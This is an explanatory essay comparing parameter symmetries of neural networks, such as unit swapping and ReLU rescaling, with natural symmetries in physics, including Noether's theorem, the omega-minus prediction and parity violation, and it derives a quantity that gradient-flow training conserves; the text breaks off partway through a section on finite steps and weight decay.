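# Designed symmetries in neural networks and natural symmetries in physics: what each can explain

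## What a symmetry is in physics and in a neural network

In physics and mathematics, a symmetry is a transformation that leaves some stated feature of a system unchanged. Physicists look for symmetries in the laws of nature and use them to infer facts about the world. Neural networks, the trained programs behind most current artificial intelligence, also have symmetries, because an engineer can change the numbers inside a network in certain ways without changing what it computes. These designed symmetries depend on how someone built the network, so a redesign could remove them, while natural symmetries belong to the laws of physics and hold whatever anyone builds.

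### Shapes, experiments and laws

Rotating a square by 90 degrees about its centre leaves its outline unchanged, but rotating it by 45 degrees does not. If one corner is painted red, the 90-degree rotation still preserves the outline but moves the red corner, so the outline has the symmetry and the painted square lacks it. The definition therefore needs to state which feature must stay the same. In Richard Feynman's popular wording, reproduced in symmetry.hu's *related definitions*, a symmetrical thing "appears exactly the same after the operation", which leaves open what has to look the same. *The Meaning and Facets of Symmetry in Physics* (Giulini, 2026) uses a cube to make the complementary point that if nothing could reveal, even in principle, that the cube had turned, nobody would have grounds for saying that it had. A symmetry claim therefore has content only if the operation changes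 something while leaving the stated feature the same.

A square has eight symmetries: four rotations (counting the one that does nothing) and four reflections. Performing any two in succession gives one of the eight, and each can be undone by one of the eight. Mathematicians call such a collection a group, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) defines symmetry as "invariance under a specified group of transformations".

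A physical law permits some motions and forbids others. When two carts collide on a level track, the same starting conditions give the same speeds afterwards, even if we move the track across the room or repeat the collision next week. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought that science depends on this consistency, since nobody could discover a law if the connections between events varied from day to day and from place to place.

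Newton's law of gravitation is symmetric under shifts in position because the force between two bodies depends only on their masses and the difference between their positions. If every body is shifted by the same distance in the same direction, those differences stay the same, so the shifted motion obeys the law if the original did. By Giulini's general test, a transformation is a symmetry of a law if it turns every motion the law allows into a motion the law also allows. The motions themselves need not be symmetric. A planet's orbit is an ellipse whose long axis points in a particular direction, even though gravity favours no direction in space.

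Many simple changes fail the test. If all the distances in a system of gravitating bodies double, the new paths require twice the acceleration, but the forces drop to a quarter, so the motion no longer fits the law. It fits again if everything also happens more slowly, by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. The two changes are a symmetry only when combined, because each compensates for the other. One of the symmetries of neural networks works by the same kind of compensation.

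### A network with two hidden units

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a fixed function called the activation function. Each sum, together with its activation function, is a hidden unit. The network then uses more weights to combine the hidden units into an output. A common activation function is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: relu(z) = max(0, z).

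Here is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

output = 3·relu(2x₁ − x₂) − 2·relu(−x₁ + 4x₂)

Unit A has incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weight 3. Unit B has incoming weights −1 and 4 and outgoing weight −2. For the input (3, 1), A gives 5 and B gives 1, so the output is 15 − 2 = 13. Practical networks stack many layers of such units and usually add a constant, called a bias, to each sum. The bias behaves like one more incoming weight.

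Training adjusts the weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. If the right answer for (3, 1) is 10, the squared error is (13 − 10)² = 9. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists one slope per weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope and then repeats. With θ for the whole list of weights and η for the step size,

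θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ).

Gradient flow is an idealisation of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the weights follow a smooth path given by dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Computers train networks in finite steps, but theorists like gradient flow because calculus applies to it directly.

### Swapping and rescaling

If units A and B swap all their weights, incoming and outgoing, the output for the input (3, 1) is −2·1 + 3·5, which is still 13. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that this holds for any input and any number of hidden units, because the output is a sum with one term per unit, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. This is called permutation symmetry, and it means that all 10! = 3,628,800 orderings of a layer of ten units compute the same function.

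This symmetry depends on the engineer's choice to apply the same activation function to every unit, and to each unit separately. Suppose the first unit used ReLU and the second used tanh, an S-shaped function that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. For the input (3, 1), the original weights would then give about 13.5 and the swapped weights about 1.0.

Next, go back to the original network, multiply A's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The incoming weights become 20 and −10 and the outgoing weight 0.3. For (3, 1), A now gives 50, which contributes 0.3 × 50 = 15 as before, and the output is still 13. This is rescaling symmetry, and it rests on a property of ReLU: for any positive c,

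relu(cz) = max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) = c·relu(z).

If the unit's sum is z and its outgoing weight is a, then (a/c)·relu(cz) = a·relu(z), so the factor cancels. It would not cancel if c were negative, since relu(−5) is 0 and −relu(5) is −5. It also would not cancel if tanh replaced ReLU, because A's contribution would fall from almost 3 to 0.3.

A tanh network does have a symmetry of its own, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reverse the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together and the output stays put. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue many such pairings of design and symmetry, among them these:

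| Design choice | Change of weights that leaves the output the same |
|---|---|
| The same activation function on each unit separately | Swap units along with all their weights |
| ReLU | Multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by it |
| Tanh | Reverse the sign of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights |
| No activation function at all | Mix the hidden units by any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the outgoing weights |
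| A softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities | Add the same list of numbers to the weights of every score |

Each of these is a parameter symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input. If an engineer changes an entry in the left-hand column, the matching entry in the right-hand column changes too.

Swapping and rescaling are very nearly the only parameter symmetries of a ReLU network. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that every symmetry that acts on all possible settings of the weights and meets a strong smoothness condition is a combination of the two. But some settings compute the same function even though swapping and rescaling can't turn one into the other. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) traces a family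 of these cases to the identity relu(z) − relu(−z) = z. In one example, three hidden units have outgoing weights of 1 and compute the sums x₁ + x₂ − 2, −x₁ − 1 and −x₂ − 1, which always add up to −4. Reversing the sign of all three sums and lowering the constant in the output by 4 leaves the function unchanged, although no swapping or positive rescaling leads from one network to the other. Such cases are exceptional. Ramakrishnan also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, any setting of the weights has another arbitrarily close to it for which swapping and rescaling produce all the settings that compute the same function.

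### The same function, a different course of training

Two networks that compute the same function have the same loss, but they may learn differently because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, their gradients can differ. In the toy network, the original and rescaled weights both give an output of 13 against a target of 10. One step of gradient descent with η = 0.001 moves the original network's output closer to the target, to about 12.1, but moves the rescaled network's output to about −2.2. In the rescaled network, A's outgoing weight is ten times smaller, and the slope of the loss with respect to it is ten times as steep, 300 instead of 30. The step therefore takes the weight from 0.3 to exactly zero, which removes unit A's contribution to the output.

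Swapping has no such effect, because the slopes change places along with the weights, so the two networks remain swapped copies of each other however long they train.

The swapped network could be counted as a second network or as the first one with its parts listed in another order. Giulini discusses the same question for particles of equal mass. If a motion satisfies Newton's law, it still does after two of the particles are exchanged. If some other property distinguishes the particles, the exchange produces a different state. If nothing does, there is one state with two descriptions, which physicists call a redundancy, or a gauge symmetry. For hidden units, the answer depends on what counts as the state, because the swap leaves the network's function unchanged but moves the network to a different point in the space of possible weights, where gradient descent operates.

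### Symmetries of the input, and symmetries with conditions

A molecule's energy stays the same when the molecule is rotated in empty space. A network that predicts the energy from the positions of the atoms should therefore predict the same energy for the rotated molecule. This is an input symmetry, because the rotation changes the input and leaves the weights alone, whereas a parameter symmetry changes the weights and holds for every input. If f(θ, x) is the network's output for weights θ and input x, a parameter symmetry T satisfies f(Tθ, x) = f(θ, x) for every x, and an input symmetry R satisfies f(θ, Rx) = f(θ, x).

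A network can easily have parameter symmetries without being symmetric in its inputs. Exchanging the toy network's inputs, from (1, 3) to (3, 1), changes the output from 13 to −22, although both parameter symmetries still hold. To make the order of the inputs irrelevant, an engineer would have to constrain the weights, for instance by giving B the incoming weights −1 and 2, which are A's in reverse order, and giving both units the same outgoing weight. Exchanging the inputs would then only exchange the two units' values, leaving their sum unchanged. Equivariant networks, whose outputs transform in step with their inputs, apply this idea to rotations and other transformations. They involve both natural and designed symmetry, since the molecule's symmetry is natural but an engineer decides whether the network will share it.

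Swapping and rescaling are exact symmetries because they preserve the output for every input and every setting of the weights. Many useful symmetries are only approximate. In 1932 Werner Heisenberg treated the proton and the neutron, whose masses nearly match, as two states of a single system, and this approximate symmetry proved very useful to physicists. A network's loss can also have an approximate symmetry, as when engineers add a small penalty on large weights, usually proportional to the sum of their squares. For the toy network, that sum is 35 both before and after the swap, but about 521 after the rescaling. Rescaling still preserves the output exactly, but it preserves the penalised loss only approximately, and less closely as the penalty gets heavier.

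A data-dependent symmetry holds only for particular inputs. If A's incoming weights change from (2, −1) to (3, −4), the output for (3, 1) is still 13, because 3·3 − 4·1 is also 5, but the output for (1, 1) changes from −3 to −6. If (3, 1) were the only training example, both networks would have the same training loss, even though their outputs differ for other inputs. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2025 that theorists had analysed data-dependent symmetries only for one data point at a time, so most results about networks concern exact symmetries.

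### Four jobs for a symmetry

Physicists use symmetries in four ways. First, they derive conserved quantities, which keep their value as a system evolves. For example, energy is conserved because the laws of physics are the same at all times, which follows from a theorem Emmy Noether proved in 1918. Second, they restrict what unknown laws can be. Einstein required that the laws be the same for all observers in uniform relative motion, which ruled out many candidates before he knew the details of the right one. Third, they predict things that nobody has observed. In 1962, physicists predicted the Omega-minus particle from a vacant place in a classification scheme. Fourth, they identify redundancy in their descriptions, as when many different electromagnetic potentials describe the same field.

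Of these jobs, exposing redundancy looks easy for a designed symmetry. The toy network has six weights, but because each unit has one free scale, only four numbers are needed to specify its function. The other three jobs are harder to judge. In *Should physical symmetries guide metaphysics?*, the philosopher López (2023) distinguishes symmetries that physicists discover from symmetries that they stipulate, and doubts that a stipulated symmetry can support conclusions about what the world is fundamentally like. An engineer who picks ReLU stipulates rescaling symmetry. It follows from a line of algebra and no experiment could refute it, so its explanatory value is open to doubt. But the engineer picks only the architecture, the loss and the training procedure. The trained weights and the path that leads to them are as unknown beforehand as the outcome of an experiment, and a designed symmetry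 would have to predict something about them to explain more than redundancy.

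## What symmetries explain and predict in physics

Physics offers well-documented examples of all four roles a symmetry can have. In each example, the result also depends on other assumptions, so it is worth tracking which part comes from the symmetry.

### Momentum from shifts in position

Two carts with masses m₁ and m₂ stand at positions x₁ and x₂ on a straight, frictionless track, with a spring between them. The spring stores an energy V(x₁, x₂), and the force on each cart is the slope of that energy with its sign reversed:

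F₁ = −∂V/∂x₁ and F₂ = −∂V/∂x₂.

Suppose that shifting both carts by the same distance a never changes the stored energy:

V(x₁ + a, x₂ + a) = V(x₁, x₂).

The right-hand side does not contain a, so the left-hand side can't change when a changes. Its rate of change at a = 0 is ∂V/∂x₁ + ∂V/∂x₂, which must therefore be zero, and so F₁ + F₂ = 0. By Newton's second law, the force on a body equals the rate of change of its momentum, p = mv. Hence

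d(p₁ + p₂)/dt = F₁ + F₂ = 0,

and the total momentum keeps its value. If carts of 1 kg and 3 kg start at rest and the spring throws the lighter one off at 6 metres per second, the heavier one must move the other way at 2 metres per second. The ratio of the speeds would be the same with a stiffer spring, or with a pair of magnets. It would change if a second spring tied the first cart to a wall, because the energy would then depend on where that cart is, as well as on the gap between the carts.

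The same symmetry restricts what an unknown force can be. Choosing a = −x₂ gives V(x₁, x₂) = V(x₁ − x₂, 0), so the energy can depend only on the gap x₁ − x₂. In three dimensions, the energy of two small round bodies could depend on six coordinates without any symmetry. Symmetry under shifts and rotations leaves only the distance between them, so an experimenter measuring the force has to vary one number instead of six.

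### Noether's theorem and its conditions

Emmy Noether's first theorem extends this derivation to many other systems. It applies when a system has an action and a continuous symmetry leaves that action unchanged. A symmetry is continuous if it can be applied in arbitrarily small amounts, as shifts and rotations can. Mirror reflection and swapping two hidden units in a neural network are not continuous.

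The Lagrangian, L, of the two carts is their kinetic energy minus their stored energy at each moment. Adding it up over the whole motion gives the action, S = ∫ L dt. Among all the ways of getting from a given start to a given finish in a given time, the carts follow one for which slight changes of path leave S the same to first order. This rule gives the same motions as Newton's law.

Now let a small transformation change each coordinate qᵢ by εQᵢ, where ε is a tiny number. If the action stays the same for every path, then along every actual motion the sum

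p₁Q₁ + p₂Q₂ + …, with pᵢ = ∂L/∂(dqᵢ/dt),

keeps its value. A shift moves both carts equally, so Q₁ = Q₂ = 1 and the sum is p₁ + p₂, as before. Rotations give angular momentum. Shifts in time give energy, although the formula then needs an extra term.

Both parts of the condition about the action matter. Newton's law of gravitation has the combined symmetry of doubling all distances and stretching all times by a factor of about 2.8, but, as Giulini explains, no conservation law corresponds to it. The transformation multiplies the action by √2, whereas it would have to leave the action unchanged or at most add a constant to it. Other systems have no suitable action. *Do symmetries "explain" conservation laws?* (Harvey Brown, 2021) gives the example of a body slowed by friction, with m dv/dt = −kv. This equation is the same at every place and time, yet the body loses both momentum and energy.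 Gradient flow is closer to friction than to frictionless motion, so conserved quantities in network training need a separate argument.

### The omega-minus

Heisenberg's approximate symmetry between protons and neutrons shows how a symmetry can predict a particle. Their masses, 938.3 and 939.6 MeV (a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass), differ by 0.14%, and the nuclear force acts almost equally on both. *Symmetries in particle physics* (Berganholi, Dorsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the force acts equally on protons and neutrons, a transformation that mixes them must turn any particle subject to the force into another state of the same kind of particle. Such particles therefore come in complete families, and an incomplete family suggests that a member has yet to be discovered.

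In the early 1960s Murray Gell-Mann and, independently, Yuval Ne'eman applied this reasoning to a larger group of transformations called SU(3). It also takes in strangeness, a number that physicists assigned to certain particles because of how they formed and decayed. SU(3) allows families of only certain sizes, among them eight and ten. By 1962 experimenters knew nine short-lived particles that would fit a family of ten:

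| Particle | Strangeness | Versions with different charge | Mass (MeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | 0 | 4 | 1238 |
| Σ* | −1 | 3 | 1385 |
| Ξ* | −2 | 2 | 1532 |
| Ω⁻ | −3 | 1 | about 1680 (predicted) |

A particle filling the empty place would have strangeness −3, a charge of −1 and the same spin as the others. The particles in each row were 147 MeV heavier than those in the row above, so adding another 147 MeV gave a predicted mass of about 1680 MeV. *70 Years of Hyperon Spectroscopy* (2025) adds that the particle had to decay by the slow weak interaction, because it was too light to break up into other particles with a total strangeness of −3.

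Barnes, Connolly and colleagues (1964) searched about 100,000 bubble-chamber photographs at Brookhaven National Laboratory and found one event that fitted the prediction, which they reported in *Observation of a Hyperon with Strangeness Minus Three*. The particle had the right charge and strangeness, lived long enough for a weak decay, and had a mass of 1686 ± 12 MeV. The current value in the Particle Data Group's *Ω− MASS* is 1672.45 ± 0.29 MeV, within half a per cent of the prediction. The same listing includes two events that photographic emulsions recorded in 1955 but that a physicist identified as omega-minus decays only in 1973. Evidence of the particle had therefore existed for years, but physicists had little reason to recognise it before they knew that the family had a missing member.

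SU(3) accounted for only part of the prediction. If the symmetry were exact, all ten particles would have the same mass, but the omega-minus is about a third heavier than the Δ. The symmetry implied a missing particle and gave its charge, strangeness and spin, while the predicted mass came from a further assumption that the symmetry fails in a way that separates the masses by equal steps. Physicists also had to assign the particles to the right families. The earlier Sakata model also used SU(3), but it described the family that includes the proton poorly.

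The quark model later explained why the symmetry exists and why it is only approximate. According to *The Eightfold Way*, the negatively charged Δ consists of three down quarks and the omega-minus of three strange quarks. Each step down the table replaces one lighter quark with a strange one, which adds roughly 150 MeV to the particle's mass. *Baryon spectroscopy* (2009) explains that the symmetry exists because the force between quarks does not depend on their type and the lightest types have approximately equal masses. SU(3) flavour symmetry thus made a striking prediction even though it was neither exact nor fundamental.

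### How an experiment refuted mirror symmetry

Until 1957 most physicists believed that the mirror image of any process allowed by the laws of nature was also allowed. NIST's *Reversal of the Parity Conservation Law in Nuclear Physics* dates this consensus to 1925. The K meson posed a puzzle because it sometimes decayed into two pions and sometimes into three, which one kind of particle could not do if the laws were mirror-symmetric. Lee and Yang (1956) examined the evidence in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions* and found that nobody had tested mirror symmetry for the weak interaction, which is responsible for these decays and for some forms of radioactivity. They proposed experiments to test it.

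One of the proposed tests used radioactive cobalt-60, whose nuclei spin and emit electrons. Imagine a nucleus that spins anticlockwise when seen from above and emits most of its electrons downwards. In a mirror standing beside it, the nucleus spins clockwise, but most of the electrons still go down. If the law is mirror-symmetric, the mirrored nucleus must also be possible. Turned upside down, it would spin anticlockwise like the original but emit most of its electrons upwards. Two nuclei of the same kind, spinning the same way, must follow the same emission pattern, so a mirror-symmetric law requires electrons to leave equally in both directions.

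Wu, Ambler and colleagues (1957), in *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay*, cooled the cobalt to about 0.003 degrees above absolute zero so that a magnetic field could line up the spins. They then counted electrons with the field pointing up and with it pointing down. More electrons came out opposite to the spin than along it. The difference faded over about six minutes as the sample warmed and the spins lost their alignment. It was absent in a control with cobalt too warm to align, which ruled out a distorted magnetic field as the cause. NIST describes the effect as the maximum possible.

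When a colleague told Wolfgang Pauli that the weak interaction violates mirror symmetry, he called it "total nonsense" and wanted the experiment repeated. He had good reason to be surprised, since gravity, electromagnetism and the strong nuclear force all appeared to be mirror-symmetric. But a natural symmetry is an empirical claim, and evidence from three forces could not guarantee that it held for the fourth. Brown lists later failures of other symmetries. In 1964 physicists found that the weak interaction also violates the combination of mirror reflection with the exchange of matter and antimatter, and in 2012 they announced that they had directly observed it violating time-reversal symmetry. They continue to test the symmetries of special relativity.

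### Accidental symmetries

Some symmetries hold without having to be assumed. Suppose a marble rolls in a bowl whose shape is symmetric under quarter turns but otherwise unknown. Near the bottom, the height of a smooth bowl is approximately ax² + bxy + cy². A quarter turn replaces x with y and y with −x, which gives cx² − bxy + ay². These two expressions must be equal, so a = c and b = 0. The height is therefore approximately a(x² + y²), which is symmetric under every rotation. Only the smaller terms left out of this approximation can vary with direction. If the height is x² + y² + x⁴ + y⁴, for example, it varies with direction by about half a per cent at a distance of 0.1 from the centre, and between 1.5 and 2 at a distance of 1.

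Physicists call this kind of symmetry accidental. The best-known example is the symmetry that conserves baryon number, which is the number of protons, neutrons and related particles minus the number of their antiparticles. When a neutron decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, baryon number is 1 before and after. Because the proton is the lightest particle with baryon number 1, conservation of baryon number explains why protons do not decay.

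The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and their non-gravitational interactions, does not assume this conservation law. Physicists impose other symmetries and include every term that those symmetries allow and that matters at low energies. None of these terms changes baryon number, apart from a quantum effect too weak to observe in ordinary matter. Like the bowl, the theory may have further terms that break the symmetry slightly, and some proposed extensions contain heavy particles that would let protons decay very rarely. Baryon number symmetry therefore explains why protons are stable, but it also has an explanation itself. Somewhat similarly, an engineer who picks ReLU for its speed or simplicity gets rescaling symmetry as a side effect.

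### Gauge symmetry as redundancy

Electromagnetism has a gauge symmetry, which means that different potentials can describe the same physical state. In one dimension, physicists calculate the electric field E from two potentials, φ and A, using E = −∂φ/∂x − ∂A/∂t. A uniform field of 5 volts per metre results from φ = −5x with A = 0, and also from φ = 0 with A = −5t. The first pair of potentials varies in space and the second in time, but no measurement can distinguish them because they give the same field.

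Giulini gives a reason to keep the redundancy. Suppose that only the distances between particles have physical meaning. A group of three particles then has three physical numbers, so two separate groups have six, but six particles taken together have 3·6 − 6 = 12. The other six numbers give the position and orientation of one group relative to the other, and the force between the groups generally depends on them. The convenient way to include them is to give every particle its own coordinates, which restores the redundancy.

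Redundancy has also helped physicists to find laws. An electron's quantum wave has a phase, an angle that can shift by the same amount everywhere without any observable effect. If physicists require that it can also shift by a different amount at each place and time, they have to add a field that compensates for the differences, and this field transforms exactly as the electromagnetic potentials do. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills generalised the procedure in 1954, and it became the basis for the modern theories of the weak and strong interactions. Brown stresses that the requirement alone has no physical content. To get electromagnetism, physicists must also assume that the new field has its own dynamics and interacts with the electron in the simplest way.

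### Constraints and by-products

Baryon number symmetry depends on which particles and forces happen to exist. Shift symmetry might depend on them too, or it might be a condition that any force would have had to meet. The philosopher Marc Lange treats this difference as central to what symmetries explain.

Lange (2011), in *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, distinguishes two ways for a conservation law to hold. It can be a constraint, which limits what forces are possible, or a coincidence, which holds only because each force that happens to exist obeys it. In a world with only gravity and magnetism, momentum conservation would be a coincidence if each force conserved momentum because of its own formula, and the general law merely summed up these two facts. It would be a constraint if both forces conserved momentum because no force could have failed to. Actual collisions would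 be the same either way, but if there had been a third force, a constraint would have required it to conserve momentum too, whereas a coincidence would give no reason to expect this.

The distinction affects what counts as an explanation. The speeds of the two carts followed from momentum conservation without any details about the spring. *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations* argues that such a derivation can explain the speeds without the mechanism only if the law is a constraint. Otherwise, the explanation has to include the spring's mechanism.

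Lange similarly treats symmetry principles as "meta-laws" that govern ordinary laws, just as ordinary laws govern events. In a short online answer, Lange (2010) described them as "constraints upon what first-order laws there could have been". On this view, shift symmetry explains why every force depends only on relative positions, and so why momentum stays constant.

Lange (2012) insists in *There sweep great general principles* that it is for science to decide whether a particular law is a constraint. The history of the weak interaction suggests how evidence could help settle the question. In 1930 Pauli proposed an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, to account for energy that seemed to go missing in radioactive decays that emit electrons. He was treating energy conservation as a constraint on an interaction that nobody yet understood, and experimenters found the neutrino in 1956.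 Mirror symmetry failed in the same kind of decay, so it had been at most a by-product of the other forces.

These episodes support the distinction but don't fully settle how to apply it. A law that survives the discovery of a new force may still be a coincidence that happens to hold for that force too. Andersen (2018), in *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, accepts that Lange's distinction marks a real difference but denies that choosing between the two sides is simply an empirical matter. Brown also points out that in general relativity, symmetry under shifts and rotations, which is among the best candidates for a constraint, holds only approximately, where the curvature of space-time is negligible. A defender of Lange would have to find the real constraint at a deeper level.

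### Whether the explanation runs only one way

The derivation for the two carts also works backwards, from momentum conservation to shift symmetry. If p₁ + p₂ stays constant wherever the carts start, then F₁ + F₂ = 0 for every pair of positions. Therefore ∂V/∂x₁ + ∂V/∂x₂ = 0 everywhere, so shifting both carts together leaves the energy unchanged.

Brown's argument rests on a general version of this point. Noether proved a converse in 1918, but she started from a mathematical identity rather than a conservation law, so her result does not quite show that every conservation law has a symmetry. Luis Martínez Alonso in 1979 and Peter Olver in 1986 proved that classes of symmetries and classes of conservation laws correspond one-to-one in systems that have an action and whose equations neither over- nor under-determine the motion. Brown concludes that the modern form of Noether's theorem gives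 no reason to say that symmetries explain conservation laws rather than the reverse; the equations of motion are the source of both.

The correspondence is between classes of transformations and classes of conserved quantities, because several transformations can correspond to one conserved quantity. For a freely moving particle, energy conservation corresponds both to starting the whole motion slightly later and to moving the particle back by a tiny multiple of its velocity without changing the time. Brown takes this as evidence against a special link between energy and the laws staying the same over time. The evidence is not very strong, because the two transformations produce the same new motion, and Brown acknowledges that only the shift in time has a straightforward meaning in the laboratory.

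Systems with more than one suitable Lagrangian give a stronger example. In convenient units, the coordinates of a marble near the bottom of a round bowl obey d²x/dt² = −x and d²y/dt² = −y. If u and w are the velocities along x and y, the usual Lagrangian is ½(u² + w²) − ½(x² + y²). It is symmetric under rotation, and Noether's theorem gives the angular momentum, xw − yu. But the Lagrangian uw − xy leads to exactly the same equations of motion. It is not symmetric under rotation, but it stays the same when x is multiplied by a positive number and y is divided by that number. Noether's theorem applied to this rescaling also gives xw − yu, so two quite different symmetries supposedly explain the same conserved quantity. Shi's *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-laws?* recounts how Smith used a non-standard Lagrangian in 2008 to argue that angular momentum conservation can hold without rotational symmetry.

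Brown still thinks that physicists have practical reasons to start from symmetries. Symmetries are usually easier to find than conservation laws, because they are often visible in the Lagrangian. In the theory of elastic solids, for example, researchers used the uniformity of a material to derive conservation laws that help calculate the forces on cracks and other defects. In 1984, Olver found further symmetries that led to new conservation laws. Symmetries are also easier to impose on a theory still being developed, as the gauge theories of the last century show. These advantages explain why physicists habitually reason from symmetries to conservation laws, but Brown grants that they do not establish whether symmetries explain conservation laws or the reverse.

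Lange has several replies. First, the modern converse counts against a position he never held. *Laws and meta-laws of nature* (2007) starts from the fact that conservation laws also entail symmetries in the Hamiltonian framework, another standard formulation of mechanics, and bases the priority of symmetries on their status as meta-laws. Second, derivations can run both ways even when explanation runs only one way. A surveyor can calculate the height of a flagpole from its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Third, the marble's rescaling symmetry depends on the particular force in this bowl, whereas rotational symmetry and angular momentum conservation hold in any round bowl, however its sides curve, so rotational symmetry is the better candidate for a constraint.

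None of this shows that the symmetry is the constraint and the conservation law is its consequence. Lange allows that conservation laws can be constraints too, and Brown quotes the physicist Peter Havas, who thought that physicists prefer symmetric theories because they already believe in the conservation laws. To give symmetries priority, Lange needs cases in which the symmetry holds without the conservation law. Brown's example of friction could be one, since a world whose basic laws resembled friction would have shift symmetry without momentum conservation. If such laws were possible, the symmetry would hold across a wider range of possible laws than momentum conservation does. But Brown also notes that conserved quantities do not in general depend on symmetries, and *Are Symmetries Laws of Laws?* (2022) uses counterexamples in both directions to argue that symmetries guide physicists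 towards laws without governing those laws. The disagreement is hard to resolve because it concerns laws that might have existed, and physicists can observe only one set of laws. An engineer, by contrast, can replace ReLU, retrain the network and see what changes.

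## Rescaling symmetry and the quantities that training conserves

Rescaling symmetry leads to a conserved quantity in training, much as shift symmetry does for the two carts. We can derive it with a short calculation using the loss, but not from Noether's theorem, because gradient flow has no inertia and no suitable action.

### A conserved quantity for one hidden unit

Take a single ReLU unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, so that the output for an input x is a·relu(wx). For any positive c, the weights cw and a/c give the same output for every input, and therefore the same loss on any data:

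L(cw, a/c) = L(w, a).

By the same reasoning as for the two carts, the rate of change of the left-hand side at c = 1 must be zero:

w·∂L/∂w − a·∂L/∂a = 0.

Under gradient flow, dw/dt = −∂L/∂w and da/dt = −∂L/∂a, so

d(w² − a²)/dt = −2(w·∂L/∂w − a·∂L/∂a) = 0.

The quantity w² − a² keeps its starting value throughout training, whatever the data. If the unit has several weights, the conserved quantity is the sum of its squared incoming weights (including any bias) minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. In the toy network from the first section, this is 4 + 1 − 9 = −4 for unit A and 1 + 16 − 4 = 13 for unit B.

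The conserved quantity helps predict the trained weights. Suppose that training starts from w = 2 and a = 1, and that the only training example has input 1 and target 3. Any positive weights whose product is 3 fit the example perfectly, such as 3 and 1, or 30 and 0.1. But gradient flow keeps w² − a² at its initial value of 3, and only one pair of positive weights meets both conditions, w ≈ 2.20 and a ≈ 1.36. If training had started from w = 1 and a = 2, it would have ended at 1.36 and 2.20 instead, so the symmetry determines the solution only in combination with the starting weights.

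The conserved quantity also limits what a unit can learn. Unit A's quantity is −4, so the square of its outgoing weight always equals 4 plus the squares of its incoming weights. The outgoing weight starts at 3 and can never fall below 2 under gradient flow, so unit A can never contribute a negative amount to the output, even if fitting the data requires one. The rescaled copy of unit A, with incoming weights 20 and −10 and outgoing weight 0.3, computes the same function, but its quantity is 499.91, so its outgoing weight can pass through zero.

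Theorists use the law to simplify their analyses. Yang and Ziyin (2025) explain in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* that it ties the size of a unit's outgoing weight to the size of its incoming weights, which leaves one fewer unknown to track. For example, if all the weights start close to zero, each unit's outgoing weight must stay nearly equal in size to its incoming weights taken together.

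### What finite steps and weight decay do

Training on a computer takes finite steps, which conserve w² − a² only approximately. Suppose w = 2 and a = 1, so the output for input 1 is 2. If the target is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the slope of the loss is −1 with respect to w and −2 with respect to a. A step of size 0.1 gives w = 2.1 and a = 1.2, and w² − a² falls from 3 to 4.41 − 1.44 = 2.97.

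The missing 0.03 has a simple source. Write g and h for the slopes with respect to w and a. After one step of size η, the quantity is

(w − ηg)² − (a − ηh)² = w² − a² − 2η(wg − ah) + η²(g² − h²).

The symmetry makes the middle term zero, but the last term remains and here equals 0.01 × (1 − 4) = −0.03. The weights with w² − a² = 3 form a hyperbola. Gradient flow follows this curve, but a finite step leaves it along a tangent. Yang and Ziyin note that each step is still perpendicular to the direction in which rescaling would move the weights. In the example, the step is (0.1, 0.2) and the rescaling direction is (2, −1).

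The error depends on the square of the step size, so smaller steps reduce it quickly. Ten steps of size 0.01 take the weights roughly as far as one step of 0.1, but lower the quantity by only about 0.002. Even with steps of 0.1, training ends with the quantity near 2.96 and the weights within 0.01 of the values that gradient flow predicts.

Weight decay has a larger effect. It shrinks every weight at a rate λ while the network trains, which is equivalent to adding the penalty on large weights that breaks rescaling symmetry. The equations become dw/dt = −∂L/∂w − λw and da/dt = −∂L/∂a − λa, and the terms that contain the loss cancel as before. What remains is

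d(w² − a²)/dt = −2λ(w² − a²),

so the quantity shrinks exponentially, in proportion to e^(−2λt). If λ = 0.1, it falls from 3 to 1.10 after 5 units of time and to 0.41 after 10, again whatever the data. As with the omega-minus, knowing how the symmetry fails leads to a further prediction.

### The test on VGG-16

In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived the quantities conserved under gradient flow, the continuous limit of gradient descent, for three parameter symmetries: the scale invariance that normalisation layers produce, the shift that leaves a softmax output unchanged, and rescaling. They then showed that a finite step size η breaks some of these conservation laws, and corrected the gradient flow equation to follow the actual steps more closely. The correction is equivalent to adding (η/4)|∇L|² to the loss.

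Write Q for the difference between the squares of the incoming and outgoing weights, and G for the same difference between the squares of their slopes. The corrected equation then gives

Q(t) = e^(−2λt)·Q(0) + η∫₀ᵗ e^(−2λ(t−s))·G(s) ds.

The first term is the starting value, which weight decay gradually erases. The second adds up the errors from finite steps, and weight decay erases the older ones. For the single step worked above, λ is 0 and G is 1 − 4 = −3. If we treat G as constant over the step, which lasts 0.1 units of time, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1 × (−3) = −0.03, which matches the result above.

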